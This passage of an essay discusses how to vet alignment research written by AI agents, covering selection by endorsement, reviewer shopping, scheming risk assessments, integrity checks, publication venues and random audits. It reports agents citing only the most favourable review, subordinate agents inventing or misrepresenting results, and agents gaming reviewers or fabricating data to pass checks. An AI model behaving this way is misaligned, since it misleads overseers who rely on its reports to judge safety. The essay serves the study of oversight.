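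Putting endorsements on a scale from 1 to 10 and picking the top paper wouldn't help, because compressing the scale doesn't change the order. A limited scale can help in training, where it caps how much a model can gain from one extremely persuasive output.

The theorems about selection also assume that quality and error are independent. A reader commenting on *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, the forum post that led to the paper, objected that an expert may judge ordinary AI safety proposals well but fail completely on one written to manipulate the expert. In another example from the discussion, experts judge very good and very bad papers perfectly but make large errors about papers within one standard deviation of average. The highest scores would then go to middling papers that the experts had overrated, so the average quality of the selected papers would level off at about one standard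 deviation above the mean, however strict the selection.

Another reader thought "catastrophic" was the wrong word for a result no better than having no selection. That is fair if the only harm is wasted effort, but in research people would also trust the selected paper more than an ordinary one, although it was no better.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that training agents for human approval will concentrate their errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. Suppose agents make 100 obvious errors, of which reviewers catch 90%, and 100 subtle ones, of which they catch 10%. If training removes errors in proportion to how often reviewers catch them, 10 obvious and 90 subtle errors remain. The total has halved, but the number that reviewers catch has fallen from 100 to 18, so the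 work appears to have improved much more than it has.

### When agents choose which reviewer to believe

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) watched agents respond to reviews over several days. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to graphics processors. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the agents' papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6.

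Before submitting, the agents could request a review from another copy of the model that was given only the finished manuscript. Across fifteen rounds of revision, this reviewer never recommended acceptance, but its most common verdict, "Weak Reject", was milder than either expert's. The agents also consulted outside tools, including the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which had accepted about half of the papers that ICLR rejected. It recommended accepting the agents' early drafts. The other reviewers were much more critical, but both agents gave too much weight to the favourable review and cited it in their final reports.

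Relying on the most favourable of several reviewers resembles selection by endorsement on a small scale. An author who does this will usually have a positive review to cite, whatever the quality of the work. Someone supervising an agent should therefore ask to see every review the agent received, or choose the reviewer themselves.

The AI reviewers noticed many of the flaws that the experts considered decisive, such as hand-picked test data. But they listed these among many minor points, and the agents couldn't tell how much each one mattered, so they added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of redesigning the study.

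More hopefully, Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempts to deceive the reviewers, and the agents abandoned appealing claims when the evidence went against them. On five occasions, subordinate agents invented or misrepresented results, and each time the lead agent caught the problem before the final draft. The lead agent had been told to double-check their work and could look at more than a manuscript, which is further evidence for artifact-aware review.

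The AI reviewers assessed only two papers, both bad, so the results can't show whether they recognise good work. The researchers point out that a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as good. The graders also knew that agents had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. A second run of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar weaknesses, but stronger models have come out since.

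### Why alignment research is hard to vet

Alignment research aims to make AI systems do what people intend. Many AI companies hope agents will do much of this research, because people may be too slow to keep up with the systems they are building. The stakes are unusually high because a company might rely on the results to decide whether a new system is safe to release.

Bowkis and colleagues describe the end product as an overall safety assessment, which estimates the chance that the next system is scheming, meaning covertly pursuing its own objective. Researchers cannot safely test this by giving a dangerous system the opportunity to do serious harm, so they have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and judge how well the results carry over. In other scientific fields, later experiments often expose a mistaken judgment, but here the mistake might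 be discovered only after the system is in use.

Agents' mistakes may also be unfamiliar. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that names a file scheming_test.py, which reveals to the model under study that it is being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so a reviewer might not think to look for it.

Even if each paper is correct, people may combine their results badly. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new system is scheming, and that ten papers each report a test for it. A harmless system always passes, and a scheming one passes each test half the time. If the tests are independent, ten passes reduce the chance of scheming to about 0.02%. But suppose all ten tests rely on the same assumption about how models behave. If that assumption has a 10% chance of being false, and a scheming system would pass every test if it were, ten passes leave a 2.5% chance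 of scheming, about a hundred times as high. More papers with the same assumption would barely lower that chance, however many people endorsed each one.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more optimistic. He sorts research by how people can evaluate it. Some work aims to improve a number, such as a model's error rate. Much of science has no single number to improve, but researchers can test ideas by experiment or check them with mathematics. In what he calls conceptual research, which includes philosophy and forecasting the distant future, people can only think and argue about whether the work is right.

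Carlsmith thinks much alignment research is ordinary experimental science, which people have a good record of evaluating. Experiments on AI models are also quick, and researchers can inspect a model's internals far more easily than a neuroscientist can inspect a brain. He therefore proposes automating the experimental work first. Agents could then run many studies on how to evaluate conceptual research, for example by planting mistakes in philosophical arguments and testing which methods help people find them. He also expects companies to work hard on evaluation in general, because they need it to automate other valuable work.

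He still sees serious obstacles, because alignment is a young field with few experts who could give feedback, and those experts disagree about which existing work is good. A system trained to match expert approval would therefore depend on which experts its developers chose. Bridging could identify work that rival camps both respect, but it needs many more ratings than a small field can supply.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Can we safely automate alignment research* adds that developers can eventually measure AI capabilities by objective results such as revenue, while alignment depends on "potentially faulty human judgement". If so, the same research agents might speed up capabilities work more than safety work.

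Much of the disagreement between Carlsmith and Bowkis's team is about how far experiments can replace judgment. Bowkis and colleagues argue that even a routine safety test involves many judgment calls, such as which behaviours to look for and how to interpret them. Carlsmith agrees that a safety case is partly conceptual, because someone has to combine the experimental results into an estimate of the risk. His plan can still work if experiments improve people's judgment enough before they have to rely on it. Neither he nor Bowkis's team suggests that approval alone would be enough.

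Many alignment researchers post their work on forums where readers vote, but upvotes are an especially doubtful source of approval because one arbitrary early vote can sway later ones. The objections in the comments on the Goodhart post were more useful than its score could have been. Commenters identified the independence assumption as the weak point, one of the authors wrote a follow-up post about it, and the published paper lists it as a limitation.

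### Checking integrity before judging quality

In *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, Hullman (2026) suggests giving automated reviewers a narrower job. She distinguishes integrity filtering, which checks that a paper is what it claims to be, from epistemic filtering, which judges how good the research is. Integrity checks look for plagiarism, invented references, and numbers that the authors' code doesn't reproduce. A paper can pass all of them and still be worthless, but one that fails usually has a real problem.

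Hullman objects to programs that go further and rank papers by signs of rigour, such as whether the authors registered their plans in advance or whether a result holds up under many different analyses. These signs can mislead in both directions. A false result may replicate every time if test questions leaked into the training data, and a real effect may fail to replicate because the study was too small. Authors will also put more effort into whatever the program rewards and less into things it can't detect, such as better theory. She therefore considers it hopeless to look for an AI reviewer that nobody can game.

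Her distinction is useful for supervising agents because integrity checks should hold up better when agents train on them. If a check tests whether the code reproduces the paper's numbers, the easiest way to pass is often to report the right numbers. An agent could still fabricate the data, so the check should rerun the experiment where possible instead of comparing the paper with files the agent supplied.

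For programs that do judge quality, Hullman asks developers to state what the signal is, what it is evidence of, which decision it will affect, when it will mislead and how authors might adapt to it. For Scientific Judge, the signal is a prediction of citations, which is evidence of future interest. It could reasonably affect which proposals a person reads first. If developers used it to reward agents, the agents might drift towards fashionable topics and attractive abstracts. Stating this risk wouldn't prevent the drift, but people would know to watch for it.

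### New venues for agents' papers

In *Three Machine Learning Publication Venues for the Research Agent Era* (2026), the machine-learning researcher Colin Raffel notes that submissions to NeurIPS doubled in a year to around 40,000. He offers three ideas for changing where agents publish, "roughly in decreasing order of ridiculousness". The most ridiculous is a journal that accepts only handwritten papers. That would slow submissions, but a person could still copy out an agent's unsound paper by hand.

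He also proposes a fully automatic journal, where AI reviewers accept or reject a paper within minutes and authors pay a modest fee to cover the review. Acceptance would mean only that the paper met basic requirements. This would save human reviewers work, and a journal limited to integrity checks would fit Hullman's distinction well.

However, the fee might not discourage many submissions, since an AI review can cost less than $1. If the reviewer had an independent 20% chance of accepting an unsound paper each time, five submissions would give the paper a 67% chance of being accepted at least once. The journal would need to limit resubmissions or keep earlier rejections visible so that agents couldn't cheaply practise getting papers past the reviewer.

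Raffel's third idea is a conference with no submissions. A committee would invite people whose work from the past year or so had proved influential. Agents couldn't flood it with papers, and other researchers would have had time to try the work and find faults. The committee would still have to avoid confusing influence with soundness, since papers that fail to replicate keep most of their citations. Its verdict would also come a year later, too late to help someone decide whether to release an AI system next month.

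### Auditing papers at random

Another option is to choose a few papers by lottery and check them thoroughly. An auditor would rerun the code, inspect the data and try to disprove the conclusion, which may take days. Because any paper could be chosen, an agent or its owner couldn't rule out an audit by writing about an obscure topic or winning early approval.

Audits need severe penalties to deter unsound papers. If auditors check 2% of papers and detect 80% of the unsound ones they check, an unsound paper has a 1.6% chance of exposure. Its submitter would still gain on average unless the loss from exposure were more than about 60 times the gain from going undetected. Someone who can open a new account for free loses almost nothing when exposed, so the penalty would have to fall on a person or company with a reputation to protect.

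Random audits are probably more valuable as a measurement. In the earlier example, where 30% of papers were sound and endorsements had a likelihood ratio of 3, an audit of 100 endorsed papers and 100 others would find about 56 sound papers in the first group and 18 in the second. Each figure would usually be within ten points of the true rate, which is accurate enough to show that endorsement is evidence of soundness. If developers repeated the audit after each round of training, they could see whether the gap was closing. If approval rose but audited soundness did not, that would be a clear warning that agents were learning to please endorsers.

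Developers would have to keep some audit results out of training, or the agents would eventually learn to satisfy the auditors as well. Audits also can't settle questions where experts disagree or share a blind spot. For those, Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one team use an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers while another team, helped by other agents, tries to find them. The organisers would know where the errors were, so they could count how many got past each method of review.
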